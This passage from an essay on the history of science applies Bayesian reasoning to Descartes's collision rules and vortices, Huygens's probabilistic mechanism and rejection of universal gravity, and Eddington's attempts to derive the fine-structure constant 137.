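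His conservation law would also have allowed both balls to move off together at speed 1, since size times speed would still total 3. In a 1645 letter quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Descartes defended rule four by saying that nature makes the smallest change that will do. To push the large ball along, the small one would have to lose more than half its speed, and with it more than half its tendency to go forward. He considered turning round a smaller change.

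The rule is nearly right when the resting body is far heavier than the moving one. A ball that hits something a thousand times as heavy rebounds at 2.994, much as a ball bounces off a wall. Rule one, in which equal bodies meet at equal speeds and both bounce back, is correct for elastic balls. In rule five, a larger body carries a smaller resting one along with it, which is how lumps of wet clay behave.

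The rules also have two faults that a reader could find without any experiment. Leibniz noticed that a small change in the balls' relative size can abruptly change the result. If a ball moving at speed 3 is 99% as large as the resting ball it hits, rule four makes it rebound at the same speed. If it is 101% as large, rule five makes both balls move forward at about 1.5. In an elastic collision, the moving ball would almost stop in both cases.

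The other fault is that the rules give different results depending on which ball is taken to be at rest. To someone moving with the small ball, it is at rest and the large one approaches at speed 3. Rule five then has the two move on together. To someone at rest with the large ball, rule four applies and has them separate at speed 3. The two observers would disagree about whether the balls stay in contact. Descartes could reply that motion and rest are really different states, but he had also written that when a body moves away from its neighbours, the neighbours equally move away from it. More intelligence would have helped here, since reasoning alone shows that the rules can't all be right.

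### Planets in a whirlpool

Descartes identified space with matter, so he could not allow any empty space between the planets. He supposed that a fluid fills the heavens and turns round the sun in a vortex, carrying the planets as a whirlpool in a river carries bits of straw. Like planets, the straws nearer the centre complete their circuits sooner, some spin as they go, and none moves in a perfect circle. He thought each planet settles where its tendency to fly outwards balances that of the particles around it. He explained weight by a similar vortex round the earth, which pushes stones down.

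The six planets then known, including the earth, all circle the sun in the same direction, which was evidence for the vortex theory. If each direction were random, all six would agree only once in 32 times, so the agreement gives five bits of evidence for a vortex over a theory that, like Newton's law of gravity, leaves the directions open. Astronomers now think the planets formed from a single rotating disc of gas and dust, so the evidence did point to a common rotation, but not to one that still pushes the planets along.

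The vortex theory failed on the details. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *René Descartes*, Newton showed that it was inconsistent with the elliptical orbits Kepler had found. Followers of Descartes used large spinning barrels to test his ideas about circling particles, and the results did not match his predictions. They never developed a mathematical version of the theory that could compete with Newton's.

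Kepler had published his ellipses in 1609, but they were only weak evidence against the vortex theory until a rival theory predicted them. Suppose the vortex theory, which implied only that orbits are not quite circular, gave Kepler's ellipses one chance in a thousand, and Newton's theory made them almost certain. The ellipses would then favor Newton's theory by ten bits, twice as much as the common direction of the orbits favors the vortex theory. But nobody had thought of Newton's theory in 1644, so a calibrated reader could have given vortices a fairly high probability and kept it there for forty years.

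### How certain Descartes claimed to be

Descartes was most confident about his general principles. At the end of the part on motion, he promises to accept only what follows from indubitable notions as evidently as a mathematical proof. He calls the collision rules self-evident. He opens the next part by claiming that nobody can doubt the truth of the principles so far.

When Descartes discusses the planets, he says it would be arrogant to claim the exact truth, and asks the reader to take what follows "simply as a hypothesis". He thinks it will be as useful as the truth if its consequences agree with observation. He even calls some of his assumptions certainly false. For example, he supposes that God began with particles of roughly equal size, which ground against one another and gradually formed stars and planets, although his faith taught that God had made the world complete. He concedes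 that reason can't show how large the particles are or how fast they move, because God could have arranged them in countless ways.

Some of this modesty may have been prudence. Descartes had withheld an earlier book when the Church condemned Galileo in 1633, and in the *Principles* he took care to argue that the earth is at rest within the fluid that carries it round the sun. But he also had a reason unrelated to the Church. In part six of *A Discourse on Method* (1637), he reports that he can deduce almost every particular effect he has met from his principles in many different ways. To find out which is right, he says, he needs experiments whose results would differ between the explanations, and he would need so many that a thousand times his income would not pay for them.

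Descartes returns to the problem at the end of the *Principles*. A craftsman can make two clocks that look alike and keep equally good time but have different mechanisms inside. God could likewise have produced everything we see by many different mechanisms, and Descartes says he has achieved enough if the one he describes fits the phenomena. In the next article he claims that his explanations are nevertheless "morally certain", meaning certain enough for the conduct of life, and in the article after that he suggests that readers may count them as absolutely certain. He then submits all of it to the judgment of the Church and makes "no firm pronouncements".

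### The letter in cipher

Descartes gives two examples of moral certainty. People who have never been to Rome are sure that it is a town in Italy, although everyone who told them so could have been lying. The second example is a Latin message in cipher. A reader guesses that every letter stands for the next one in the alphabet, and the resulting text makes good sense. The writer could have used a different cipher and meant something else, but Descartes thinks this is hardly credible, especially if the message is long. He compares this with his physics, arguing that he has explained magnetism, fire and the fabric of the whole world from a few principles, and that false principles could hardly have made so much fit together.

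This is an argument about likelihoods, made ten years before Pascal and Fermat worked out the beginnings of probability theory, and it is a good argument for ciphers. Suppose that under a wrong key each word has one chance in a hundred of turning into Latin that fits the rest. The chance that a wrong key turns a twenty-word letter into sensible Latin is then one in 10^40. An alphabet of 23 letters has only 22 wrong shifts. If the writer could scramble the alphabet in any order, there would be about 2.6 × 10^22 keys, but the chance that at least one wrong key worked would still be only about one in 4 × 10^17. With only five words, trillions of wrong scrambles would make sense, so Descartes was right that the length matters.

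The reader of the letter has to apply the same key to every word, because a new key for each word could turn almost any letter into almost any message. **Descartes's physics allowed something close to a new key for each phenomenon**, since his principles required only that the size, shape and motion of particles explain everything. He added tiny screws that pass through threaded channels to explain magnets, with left-handed and right-handed threads for the two poles, and spinning spheres to explain colours. Dellsén, in *Certainty and Explanation in Descartes' Philosophy of Science*, asks why the magnetic particles should be shaped like screws rather than spikes, and the *Principles* contains no good answer.

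If Descartes could deduce nearly any effect in many ways, he would probably have succeeded whether or not his principles were true. If true principles always let him fit a phenomenon and false ones let him fit it 95% of the time, then fitting twenty phenomena gives a likelihood ratio of 2.8, or about 1.5 bits, compared with 133 bits from the twenty words of the letter.

The vortices have the same weakness. Descartes did not independently measure the fluid's speed at each distance from the sun, so he could suppose whatever flow seemed to fit the planets' motions. He also knew the facts before he explained them. A precise prediction of something nobody had yet seen, like the bright spot that Poisson derived from Fresnel's theory, would have been much stronger evidence. Descartes even argued that the starting arrangement of the particles hardly matters, because matter obeying his laws must pass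 through every form it can take and will eventually reach the present one. Since his theory leads to the present world from almost any beginning, the existence of that world gives the theory little support.

### Whether Descartes was a deductivist

Historians disagree about whether Descartes meant to deduce physics from first principles. In *Descartes*, Gaukroger traces the picture of Descartes as a pure deductivist largely to Kuno Fischer, a German historian writing in the 1870s. Fischer divided earlier modern philosophers into rationalists and empiricists to present Kant as the one who solved their problems.

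Gaukroger gives several reasons to doubt that Descartes hoped to deduce his physics from his own existence and that of a good God. By the end of the *Principles* Descartes has explained sunspots, quicksilver and the brackish water in certain wells, and it is hard to believe that anyone hoped to deduce all this from those premises. About nine tenths of his large correspondence concerns science, including two letters of 1629 with detailed designs for a machine to grind lenses. He had a low opinion of deduction because he thought its conclusions never go beyond its premises.

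The remaining reason is that Descartes's contemporaries thought he reasoned from hypotheses. After Newton publicly rejected hypotheses in science, critics faulted Descartes for offering mere hypotheses where Newton's physics offered certainty, which is almost the reverse of the modern complaint.

According to Gaukroger, Descartes discovered his results by solving problems and used deduction to present them. His work on the rainbow is the best example. He filled a glass globe with water to stand for a raindrop, held it up in sunlight, and saw a brilliant red when the angle to his eye was about 42 degrees and a fainter red at about 52. He covered parts of the globe to trace the path of the light inside it. Then he used the refraction of water to calculate where the bows should appear, and the result agreed with what he had seen.

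Other scholars interpret the evidence differently. Hatfield (1988), in *Science, Certainty, and Descartes*, rejects both Alexandre Koyré's description of Descartes as a pure a priorist and Desmond Clarke's thesis that he was an empiricist. Daniel Garber holds that Descartes long demanded certainty in science and admitted only late in the *Principles* that this programme had failed. Dellsén objects that Descartes still demanded certainty in both that book and the preface to its French edition. Dellsén thinks the screws and whirlpools were meant only to show that matter in motion could explain everything, so they did not have to be the true mechanisms.

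Hatfield's own account fits the texts best. He argues that from the 1630s Descartes reserved absolute certainty for his metaphysical foundations and accepted less certainty about particular mechanisms. Descartes continued to use "deduce" for both, but Hatfield suggests that for the mechanisms it had its older sense of "lead out". In 1638 Descartes told his friend Marin Mersenne that it is impossible to give geometrical proofs in matters that depend on physics.

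The charge about certainty is therefore fair against the laws and the collision rules, which Descartes presented as beyond doubt. It is much weaker against the vortices, although he wavers on how certain they are in his last few articles. The charge about content holds against all three.

### A tentative believer meets a failed test

A reader in 1644 could have liked Descartes's arguments and still given his seven collision rules only a 90% probability of being right. Suppose this reader rolls a small hard ball at a larger one and the larger one moves off. This result has a probability of 0.01 if the rules are right, to allow for some blunder, and 0.5 if they are wrong, because they could be wrong in some other way. The likelihood ratio is 0.02, so the odds that the rules are right fall from 9:1 to 0.18:1, a probability of about 15%.

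Descartes admits that experience often seems to conflict with his collision rules, but explains that they hold only for perfectly hard bodies isolated from all others, and that no bodies in our part of the universe are like that. He also argues that the particles of a fluid such as air strike a resting body equally from every side, so their pushes balance and the slightest extra push will set the body moving.

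To get from the rules to a prediction about real balls, the reader therefore needs an auxiliary assumption, that the balls are hard enough and isolated enough for the rules to apply. When the prediction fails, the assumption can take the blame. Suppose the reader thinks there is an even chance that real balls don't meet the conditions, and that in that case the result has a probability of 0.3. The probability of the result if the rules are true is now

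0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.155

The likelihood ratio rises from 0.02 to 0.31, so the odds fall only to 2.8 to 1 and the reader still gives the rules a 74% probability. Descartes said that no real bodies meet the conditions, which is a stronger claim than an even chance that they don't. With the same 0.3, his claim would leave the probability of the rules at 84%.

This calculation is rational. Real balls do differ from ideal ones, and a physicist who dropped a theory at every failed test would have no theories left. Repeating the test would also lower the reader's confidence in the rules despite the excuse, because each failure is still somewhat more probable if the rules are false. After ten failures with the same kind of balls, that confidence would fall from 90% to about 3%. Without the excuse, two failures would bring it below 1%.

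This gradual correction depends on the figure of 0.3. If the reader thinks that soft balls in air could do anything, and so gives the result a probability of 0.5 in that case too, the probability of the rules falls to about 82% and stays there, however many tests fail. Descartes came close to putting his readers in this position, because he told them to take account of every body that touches the colliding pair but gave no method for calculating the effect.

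Descartes treated another awkward case in the same way. By rule five, a hand ought to snap an iron nail easily, since the hand is much larger than either half of the nail. He replied that a hand is soft, so only the part that touches the nail acts on it.

A reader could test the excuse. If softness and air are to blame, harder balls in thinner air should follow rule four more closely. The excuse was doubtful from the start, since the air surrounds both balls, and *The new science* says it is hard to see why it should make the larger one easier to move. If better balls cut the chance that the conditions fail from 50% to 10%, a single failed test leaves the rules 41% likely to be true, rather than 74%. Such tests were possible in 1644, because they needed only hard balls and string.

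Tentative belief would therefore have helped Descartes with the collision rules, provided he was willing to put a number on his excuse. It would have helped much less with the vortices, which hardly depended on the rules. Even for collisions, a reader whose confidence in the rules has dropped to 15% is 85% confident only that they are wrong, and can't predict from that how fast either ball will move. Someone still had to think of better rules, as Christiaan Huygens did.

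## Huygens: the same hypotheses held as probable

Huygens (1629–1695) is about the closest historical example of someone who held Descartes's physics tentatively. He was a Dutch mathematician and physicist whose father was a friend of Descartes, and he shared Descartes's view that bodies act on each other only by contact. But he usually offered his theories of nature as probable. He had also studied probability itself, and published a treatise on probability problems in 1657, according to a University of St Andrews biography. If overconfidence was the main thing wrong with Descartes's physics, Huygens should have done much better from the same starting point. The comparison is imperfect because he also had forty more years of observations.

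### Degrees of probability

In the preface to his *Treatise on Light* (1690), Huygens wrote that geometers prove their propositions from principles that nobody can dispute, whereas physicists have to verify their principles by the conclusions they draw from them. He thought this could still give a probability "scarcely less than complete proof" if a great many conclusions agreed with experiment and, above all, if the theory predicted new phenomena that observers then found. Descartes's argument from the letter in cipher had not required such predictions.

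The *Treatise* applies this kind of reasoning to the speed of light. Descartes had argued from eclipses of the moon that light arrives instantly. If light took an hour to travel between the earth and the moon, an eclipsed moon would appear about 33 degrees away from the point opposite the sun, but astronomers saw no such lag. Huygens calculated that if the trip took ten seconds, the lag would be less than a tenth of a degree, which is hard to notice. Eclipses were therefore strong evidence against a slow speed of light but very weak evidence against a fast, finite one. (The trip actually takes about 1.3 seconds.) Huygens adopted a finite speed as a hypothesis, and became much more confident of it when the astronomer Ole Rømer found evidence for it in the eclipses of Jupiter's moons.

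He also dropped a theory when experiments contradicted it. In 1668 he worked out how bodies move through air by assuming that resistance is proportional to speed, which he considered very likely. Experiments in Paris then showed that it is proportional to the square of the speed. In his *Discourse on the Cause of Gravity* (1690), reprinted in his *Oeuvres complètes. Tome XXI. Cosmologie* (1944), he says that he saw his new theory overturned, or at least made useless.

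Huygens was much less tentative about what kind of explanation to look for. The *Treatise* declares that physicists must explain all natural effects by mechanical motions, "or else renounce all hopes of ever comprehending anything in Physics". In the preface to the *Discourse*, he admits that his theory of gravity is open to doubt, but adds that if its main hypothesis is false, there is little hope of finding the true one within sound philosophy. In Bayesian terms, he spread his probability over many mechanical theories and left very little for theories of any other kind.

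### His verdict on Descartes

In the 1690s Huygens wrote notes on Adrien Baillet's new biography of Descartes. The notes appear in Huygens's *Oeuvres complètes. Tome X. Correspondance 1691-1695* (1905). He recalled reading the *Principles* at 15 or 16 and thinking everything in it went splendidly. Whenever he met a difficulty, he assumed he had failed to understand. He compared the book to a novel that makes the same impression as a true history. Over the years he found one falsehood after another, and in the end he accepted almost nothing in Descartes's physics.

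In his notes, Huygens criticized both Descartes's claim to certainty and the content of his physics. He wrote, in translation, that Descartes "had found the way to make his conjectures and fictions pass for truths". Descartes asserted his collision laws without proof and allowed readers to consider his whole physics false if those laws were false. Huygens compared this to proving the laws by swearing an oath. Only one of them was true. Huygens thought Descartes should have presented his system as an attempt to say what was likely, using only mechanical principles, and invited others to search for themselves. Instead, his followers believed they already knew the causes of everything and wasted their time defending him.

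Huygens had met this deference in his own teacher, Frans van Schooten. In 1654 van Schooten advised him not to waste time on the collision rules, because a mind as sublime as Descartes's would hardly have published something untrue, according to Huygens's *Oeuvres complètes. Tome XVI. Percussion* (1929). But in his notes on Baillet, Huygens also wrote that Descartes's assurance had done some good, because it made him famous and so provoked other people to correct him and look for something better.

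### Collisions on a boat

Huygens had begun to doubt the collision rules by January 1652, especially the fourth, under which a small ball can never move a larger one at rest. In *On Huygens’ derivation of the laws of elastic collisions*, Van Holten (2025) reconstructs how Huygens replaced them. Huygens assumed that a moving body keeps its speed and direction unless something interferes, and that two equal hard balls that meet at equal speeds bounce back at those speeds. He also assumed that collisions follow the same rules on a smoothly moving boat as on the shore.

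Suppose a boat moves along a canal at speed 1, and a passenger rolls two equal balls towards each other, each at speed 1 relative to the boat. Both bounce back at speed 1. Someone on the bank sees one ball moving at speed 2 hit a ball at rest. After the collision, the first ball is at rest and the second moves off at speed 2. The rule for equal speeds therefore gives a rule for hitting a ball at rest, without a new experiment.

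Unequal balls need one more step. In October 1652 Huygens told van Schooten that if two balls collide at speeds inversely proportional to their masses, each bounces back at the speed it had before the collision, and he believed he could derive every other case from this one. Suppose a ball of mass 1 moving at speed 3 hits a resting ball of mass 2. A passenger on a boat moving forward at speed 1 sees the small ball approach at speed 2 and the large one approach from the other side at speed 1, so the passenger sees each bounce back at the same speed. Adding the boat's speed shows that, seen from the bank, the small ball goes backward at speed 1 and the large one forward at speed 2, as elastic balls do.

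To justify his rules for unequal balls, Huygens imagined that the balls got their speeds by falling, then turned upward after colliding and rose as high as their new speeds would carry them. Galileo had shown that this height is proportional to the square of the speed. The balls' common centre of gravity can't rise above its starting height, or a machine could lift weights without anything powering it. Since the collision could also run in reverse, the centre can't finish lower either. The sum of each mass times its speed squared must therefore stay the same.

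Descartes's fourth rule passes this test on the bank, where the sum is 9 before and after the collision. On the boat, the sum is 6 before and 18 after, so the centre of gravity would rise to three times its original height, which Huygens's premises rule out.

Being tentative helped Huygens because, when he met a difficulty, he could consider that it might be Descartes's mistake rather than his own. But the correct rules came from better premises, and he was hardly tentative about the result. He replied to van Schooten that if any of Descartes's rules after the first were true, he could no longer tell truth from falsehood.

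Huygens's rules also depend on an idealization, since no body is perfectly hard. In an example from Huygens's editors, two rods of equal thickness, one twice as long as the other, collide end to end at equal speeds, and two thirds of their energy of motion goes into vibrations. But slow-moving balls, which touch only over a small area, follow his rules very closely. An experimenter can therefore test Huygens's rules directly, whereas Descartes could explain away almost any result that contradicted his own rules by blaming soft bodies and surrounding air.

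### What Newton changed

Huygens presented a theory of gravity to the Academy of Sciences in Paris in 1669. He saw that Descartes's vortex round the earth would push bodies towards its axis rather than the earth's centre, so he supposed a fluid that moves round the centre in every direction at once. He tried to show the effect with a round vessel of water and crushed sealing wax on a turntable. When he stopped the table suddenly, the water kept turning, but the wax dragged on the bottom and gathered in a heap in the middle. He calculated that the fluid must circle the earth in about 85 minutes, 17 times as fast as a point on the equator, to produce the weight we observe.

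Huygens kept one-way vortices like Descartes's for the planets until he read Newton's *Principia* (1687) at 58. In a manuscript note that his editors quote, he wrote that Newton had destroyed the vortices. In the *Discourse* he says he can hardly doubt Newton's account of the planets, in which gravity towards the sun weakens with the square of the distance. It explained why the orbits keep their different tilts and how comets can cross the solar system against the vortices' supposed current.

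He also accepted Newton's check on the moon. The moon is 60 earth radii away, so gravity there should be 1/3,600 of its strength at the surface. Huygens already knew that the earth's rotation reduces weight at the equator by 1/289. The moon travels a circle 60 times as large as the equator and takes about 27.4 times as long to do it. The outward tendency is proportional to the radius divided by the square of the time, so at the moon it is 1/289 multiplied by 60/27.4², or about 1/3,600 of surface gravity, which balances the predicted gravity.

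Huygens admitted that he had never thought of extending gravity as far as the planets, because Descartes's vortices had once seemed very likely to him and were still in his mind. His belief in the vortices kept him from considering a better hypothesis, even though he thought them only probable.

Huygens also kept contact action, and extended his own many-directional fluid to the sun. He noted in a manuscript that if the fluid's speed is inversely proportional to the square root of the distance, its push is inversely proportional to the square of the distance, as in Newton's law. Like Descartes, he had chosen the fluid's speed to fit what it was supposed to explain.

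### The shape of the earth

Newton also held that every particle of matter attracts every other. Huygens wrote in the *Discourse* that he could not admit this, because he thought it clear that no principle of mechanics could explain such an attraction. In Huygens's theory, the fluid would push bodies towards a centre even if the earth weren't there, whereas in Newton's the earth's pull is the sum of the pulls of its parts. The theories agree about the planets but predict different shapes for the earth.

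To calculate the earth's shape, both men imagined it as a ball of water with one shaft of water running from the centre to a pole and another from the centre to the equator. Huygens assumed that gravity is constant inside the earth, apart from the effect of rotation. Rotation makes the water in the equatorial shaft lighter by 1/289 at the surface and by nothing at the centre, an average of 1/578, so the equatorial shaft has to be about 1/578 longer to balance the polar one.

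In Newton's theory, gravity weakens towards the centre of a uniform earth, and the bulge changes the pull. Together these effects raise the flattening from one half to five quarters of 1/289. Huygens quotes Newton's result as 1/231, and later editions of the *Principia* have 1/230.

| | Flattening | Equatorial radius minus polar radius |
|---|---|---|
| Huygens | 1/578 | 11 km |
| Newton | 1/230 | 28 km |
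| Modern measurement | 1/298 | 21 km |

Newton's figure is closer, though it is nearly 30% too large. The error comes from the auxiliary assumption that the earth has the same density throughout. A denser core reduces the flattening that Newton's law predicts, and if all the mass were at the centre, his law would give Huygens's 1/578. Physicists can check the density separately, so adjusting it is unlike Descartes's habit of inventing particles to suit each phenomenon. In 1798 Cavendish measured the attraction between lead balls and found that the earth is about five and a half times as dense as water, roughly twice as dense as ordinary surface rock. His experiment also showed directly that bodies attract each other.

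Pendulums provided the earliest evidence of how gravity varies over the earth. In 1672 the French astronomer Jean Richer found that a pendulum beating seconds had to be 1¼ lines (2.8 mm) shorter at Cayenne, near the equator, than in Paris. The earth's rotation alone would account for a difference of about 0.85 of a line, and Newton's theory predicted a value about midway between that and Richer's. Modern values of gravity imply about 1.3 lines, so Richer was nearly right and both predictions were too small.

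The Lapland survey of 1736 implied a flattening even larger than Newton's, and later surveys brought the figure down towards 1/298.

### Whether the evidence or the prior misled him

In 1690 Huygens had a good reason to distrust Richer. The Dutch East India Company had tested two of Huygens's pendulum clocks on the ship *Alcmaer* to find longitude at sea. On the voyage home from the Cape of Good Hope in 1687, the uncorrected clocks put the ship's course through the middle of Ireland. After Huygens corrected them for the earth's rotation alone, they placed the Dutch island of Texel within 19 km of where he believed it to be.

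Schliesser and Smith (1996), in *Huygens's 1688 Report to the Directors of the Dutch East India Company*, recalculated the course using the alternatives. The position of Texel was off by 66 km using Newton's theory and by 106 km using Richer's pendulum. They write that Huygens had "cogent empirical reasons" to reject universal gravity. They also argue that the variation of gravity with latitude, together with the earth's flattening, was the only clear evidence in the *Principia* that could distinguish attraction between all particles from an inverse-square law for the heavens.

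Huygens had relied on a longitude for the Cape that Jesuit astronomers had measured, so his position for Texel was wrong by about 47 km. Relative to the true position, his own correction was off by 28 km and Newton's by 19 km.

The strength of the voyage's evidence against Newton depended on how accurate Huygens thought that longitude was. If errors follow a bell curve with a typical size of 20 km, misses of 19 km and 66 km favour rotation alone by about 150 to 1, or seven bits. If the typical error is 47 km, they favour it by only 2.5 to 1, or a little over one bit. Huygens wrote that he knew from another source that the longitude was not far from the truth. He was also waiting for the results of a second voyage that the Company's directors had ordered.

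These data justified some doubt about the size of Newton's effect, but they don't explain why Huygens refused the principle. Huygens's editors report that before he received the *Principia*, he told the mathematician Nicolas Fatio de Duillier that he didn't mind if Newton wasn't a Cartesian, as long as Newton didn't offer "suppositions like that of attraction". In the *Discourse* he declined to examine Newton's calculation of the earth's shape, partly because he rejected the principle behind it. Someone who gave universal attraction even a 10% chance would have had good reason to examine a calculation that could test it.

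His belief in contact action didn't require this refusal. Fatio had a mechanical theory in which each body screens every other, so that bodies seem to attract one another. In a letter printed with Huygens's correspondence, Fatio says he had shown both Newton and Huygens how a mechanical cause could produce mutual attraction and the inverse-square law. Such theories were available to Huygens, though physicists later abandoned them, and they gave a strict mechanist a reason to take universal attraction seriously.

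Huygens's distrust of forces that cross empty space had some merit. Newton didn't claim that gravity was essential to matter, and van Holten notes that general relativity eventually superseded both Newton's action at a distance and the mechanical theories meant to explain it. But Huygens's alternative, a fluid of colliding particles, was false, and it gave the wrong shape for the earth.

The evidence from the *Alcmaer* would have had little lasting effect if Huygens's prior for universal attraction had been moderately low. Starting from 10%, a likelihood ratio of 2.5 against it would have left about 4%, and later evidence that favoured it by 1,000 to 1 would have raised that to 98%. Starting from one in a billion, the same evidence would have left it at about one in 2.5 million. Huygens's words suggest that his prior was very low, and he stayed within mechanical philosophy through all the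 changes of mind described here. In August 1694 he told Leibniz that he still knew of no serious objection to his theory of gravity. He died the following year, four decades before the Lapland survey, so we cannot know whether its results would have changed his mind.

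## Eddington: deriving the number 137

Arthur Eddington, the Cambridge astronomer who in 1919 helped confirm Einstein's prediction that the sun bends starlight, was much less tentative than Huygens. From 1929 until his death in 1944, he tried to calculate the constants of physics by reasoning. He published his best-known derivation knowing that it disagreed with the measured value. If overconfidence was ever the only fault in rationalist physics, it should have been in Eddington's case, because he claimed great certainty about a number that laboratories could check.

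### Counting the entries in an array

The fine-structure constant measures how strongly charged particles act on each other. It equals 2πe²/hc, where e is the charge of the electron, h is Planck's constant and c is the speed of light. The units cancel, so the result is the same in metres or in feet. It is about 1/137. The electron in Niels Bohr's early model of hydrogen moves at this fraction of the speed of light. Eddington worked with the inverse, hc/2πe².

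His starting point was an equation for the electron that Paul Dirac had published in 1928. Eddington found 16 independent elements in its algebra, and for a pair of electrons he set up an array of 16 rows and 16 columns. He argued from the exclusion principle, which governs how the description of two electrons changes when they swap places, that only the symmetrical terms count. In a symmetrical array, row 3, column 5 holds the same entry as row 5, column 3. Sixteen entries lie on the diagonal and the other 240 form 120 equal pairs, so the number of independent entries is

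16 + 120 = 16 × 17 / 2 = 136

Eddington's paper *The charge of an electron* (1929) identifies this count with hc/2πe². Since a count is a whole number, the inverse of the constant had to be exactly 136.

The arithmetic is correct, but it isn't clear why the number of entries in an array should equal the strength of a force. Kilmister (1995), in *Electric charge*, puts this connection first among the problems Eddington faced.

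The measured value was 137.1. Eddington noted that this differed from his prediction of 136 by about three times the probable error (the margin that half of all errors fall within), but wrote, "I cannot persuade myself that the fault lies with the theory." A year later, in *The interaction of electric charges*, he recalled his earlier remark that small mistakes were unlikely in a count of this kind, admitted that he seemed to have made one, and raised the prediction to 137. He argued that two electrons can also change their distance from each other, which adds one degree of freedom unlike the other 136.

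Eddington's reasons for the extra unit kept changing. In 1932, *Theory of electric charge* derived 137 from the fact that two electrons are interchangeable, and he thought this completed the theory. Durham (2006), in *Sir Arthur Eddington and the Foundations of Modern Physics*, reports that Eddington's last book justified 137 by a correction for changing from one kind of coordinates to another. The Royal Society's archive summarizes two referees' reports on the 1932 paper. Jeans (1932), in *Referee's report by James Hopwood Jeans*, called it the "third or fourth shot at this problem" and complained that each attempt was more complicated than the last. Dirac (1932), in *Referee's report by Paul Adrien Maurice Dirac*, could not understand the paper at all, but thought it seemed very important and recommended publication.

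### Physics from the conditions of knowledge

Eddington wanted to derive all the fundamental laws and constants from the way physicists obtain knowledge. Broad explains the idea in *Sir Arthur Eddington's The philosophy of physical science* with Eddington's analogy of a fishing net. Someone who always fishes with the same mesh will never catch a fish below a certain size. He might take this for a law about fish, but he could have deduced it by looking at the net. Eddington thought all the fundamental laws of physics were of this kind.

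The analogy supports less than Eddington needed. The mesh sets the minimum size of fish the net can catch, but the fisherman still has to haul in the net to learn how many fish there are. Eddington claimed to deduce the number of protons and electrons in the universe, which he calculated as 2 × 136 × 2²⁵⁶, or about 3 × 10⁷⁹. Today in Science History quotes him giving the number of protons to all 80 digits.

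In a 1936 book, Eddington imagined an intelligence that knew nothing of our universe but understood how the human mind interprets its sensations. He thought it could work out all the physics we have learned by experiment, including the existence and properties of radium, but not the size of the earth.

*On Arthur Eddington's Theory of Everything*, by the historian Kragh (2015), collects Eddington's statements about how sure he was. Eddington wrote in 1932 that he had obtained 137 "by pure deduction", using only accepted hypotheses of wave mechanics. In 1936 he called his whole theory "purely deductive" and expected observation to provide only a "perfunctory verification". He also warned against putting too much confidence in observations until theory had confirmed them. He sometimes hedged, writing in the 1930 paper that even a second attempt was unlikely to be final.

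Eddington left a nearly complete manuscript, which the mathematician Edmund Whittaker published in 1946 as *Fundamental Theory*. He took three measured constants as given and calculated the others from them. The first two columns below come from Kragh.

| | Eddington | Measured in the 1940s | Measured now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse fine-structure constant | 137 | 137.009 | 137.036 |
| Proton mass / electron mass | 1836.34 | 1836.27 | 1836.15 |
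| Electron charge (10⁻¹⁰ esu) | 4.8033 | 4.8025 | 4.8032 |
| Expansion rate of the universe (km/s per megaparsec) | 572 | 560 | about 70 |

Eddington's value for the electron charge was more accurate than the measurement of the time. But his theory also agreed with the astronomers' figure for the expansion rate, which was about eight times too high because they had badly underestimated the distances to other galaxies. A correct theory would have contradicted that figure. Eddington had also changed his mass ratio from an earlier value of 1847.6, and both values were close to the measurements available when he derived them.

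### Objections to the method and to the physics

Some critics disputed that anyone could do physics this way. In May 1937 the astrophysicist Herbert Dingle attacked Eddington, Dirac and the Oxford cosmologist Arthur Milne in *Nature* as modern Aristotelians who based science on invention instead of observation. Milne held that his theorems about motion only needed to be free of contradictions. *Nature* printed a supplement of replies the next month. Dirac replied that science needs a balance between building up from observations and deducing from speculative assumptions. In a 1943 lecture, the physicist Max Born argued that successful theories had grown out of experimental facts, and advised would-be prophets in science to study those facts.

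E. F. Caldin made the charge of false certainty more precise in *Eddington, Physics and Philosophy*. Eddington's deductions used relativity and quantum theory as premises, and physicists believe those theories because of experiments. A conclusion can't be more certain than its premises, so Eddington's results could be at most probable.

Specialists in quantum theory objected instead that the physics was wrong. Wolfgang Pauli called the 1929 derivation "romantic poetry, not physics" in a letter. At a conference in Poland in 1938, according to *Oscar Klein and Gauge Theory*, Eddington assumed that everyone accepted his calculation of the constant. The Dutch physicist Hendrik Kramers replied that the talk seemed to concern another quantum theory, which contradicted the ordinary one in many places. In a 1942 paper, Dirac and two colleagues called Eddington's use of relativistic quantum mechanics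 confused. Erwin Schrödinger supported Eddington enthusiastically for a few years, then admitted that he could not understand an important part of the theory.

### Agreement that was too good

The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, a founder of modern Bayesian statistics, criticized rationalist physics. In *Theory of Probability*, Jeffreys (1948) calls the idea that scientific method reduces to deductive logic "the most fundamental fallacy of all", because it leaves out induction. This objection applies equally to Milne and Eddington. Like Caldin, Jeffreys also thought that a great deal of observation had gone into what Eddington called the theory of knowledge.

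Jeffreys then tested fifteen of Eddington's constants. He divided the difference between each predicted and observed value by its standard error, squared the results and added them up. If the theory and the stated errors are right, the total should be around 15. It was at most 2.9, and a total that low would occur by chance about once in 3,000 times. Jeffreys wrote that the observations agreed with the theory "far better than they have any business to do".

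Jeffreys saw two possible explanations. Eddington might have adjusted the numbers until they fitted, or the experimenters might have stated errors two or three times too large. If the real errors were a little under half the stated ones, the total would be about 15 and nothing would need explaining. Jeffreys refused to accept the first explanation until someone had reanalysed the experiments and excluded the second.

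The fifteen matches also support the theory less than they seem to. Nine of them involve only the charge and mass of the electron, the mass of the proton and Planck's constant. Apart from small corrections, these four follow from the three constants that Eddington took from experiment and two of his own numbers, 137 and the mass ratio. Anyone who got those two numbers nearly right, by whatever means, would have matched all nine.

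### How many formulas could have matched

In January 1931 the German journal *Die Naturwissenschaften* printed a short parody of Eddington that its editors had taken for serious work. Three young physicists in Cambridge, Guido Beck, Hans Bethe and Wolfgang Riezler, had written it. They argued that a crystal has to lose 2 × 137 − 1 degrees of freedom to reach absolute zero, and that absolute zero therefore lies at −273 degrees. The formula gives the right number even though 273 depends on the Celsius scale, which starts at the freezing point of water and has nothing to do with electrons.

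A match is weaker evidence when the theorist could have used more formulas. Suppose the constant has no simple formula, and each formula tried gives a random whole number from 101 to 200. One formula then has a 1% chance of giving 137. If a true theory would certainly give 137, a match from that one formula has a likelihood ratio of 100 in the theory's favour.

| Formulas available | Chance that at least one gives 137 | Likelihood ratio for the theory |
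|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100 |
| 10 | 10% | 10 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.6 |
| 500 | 99% | 1.0 |

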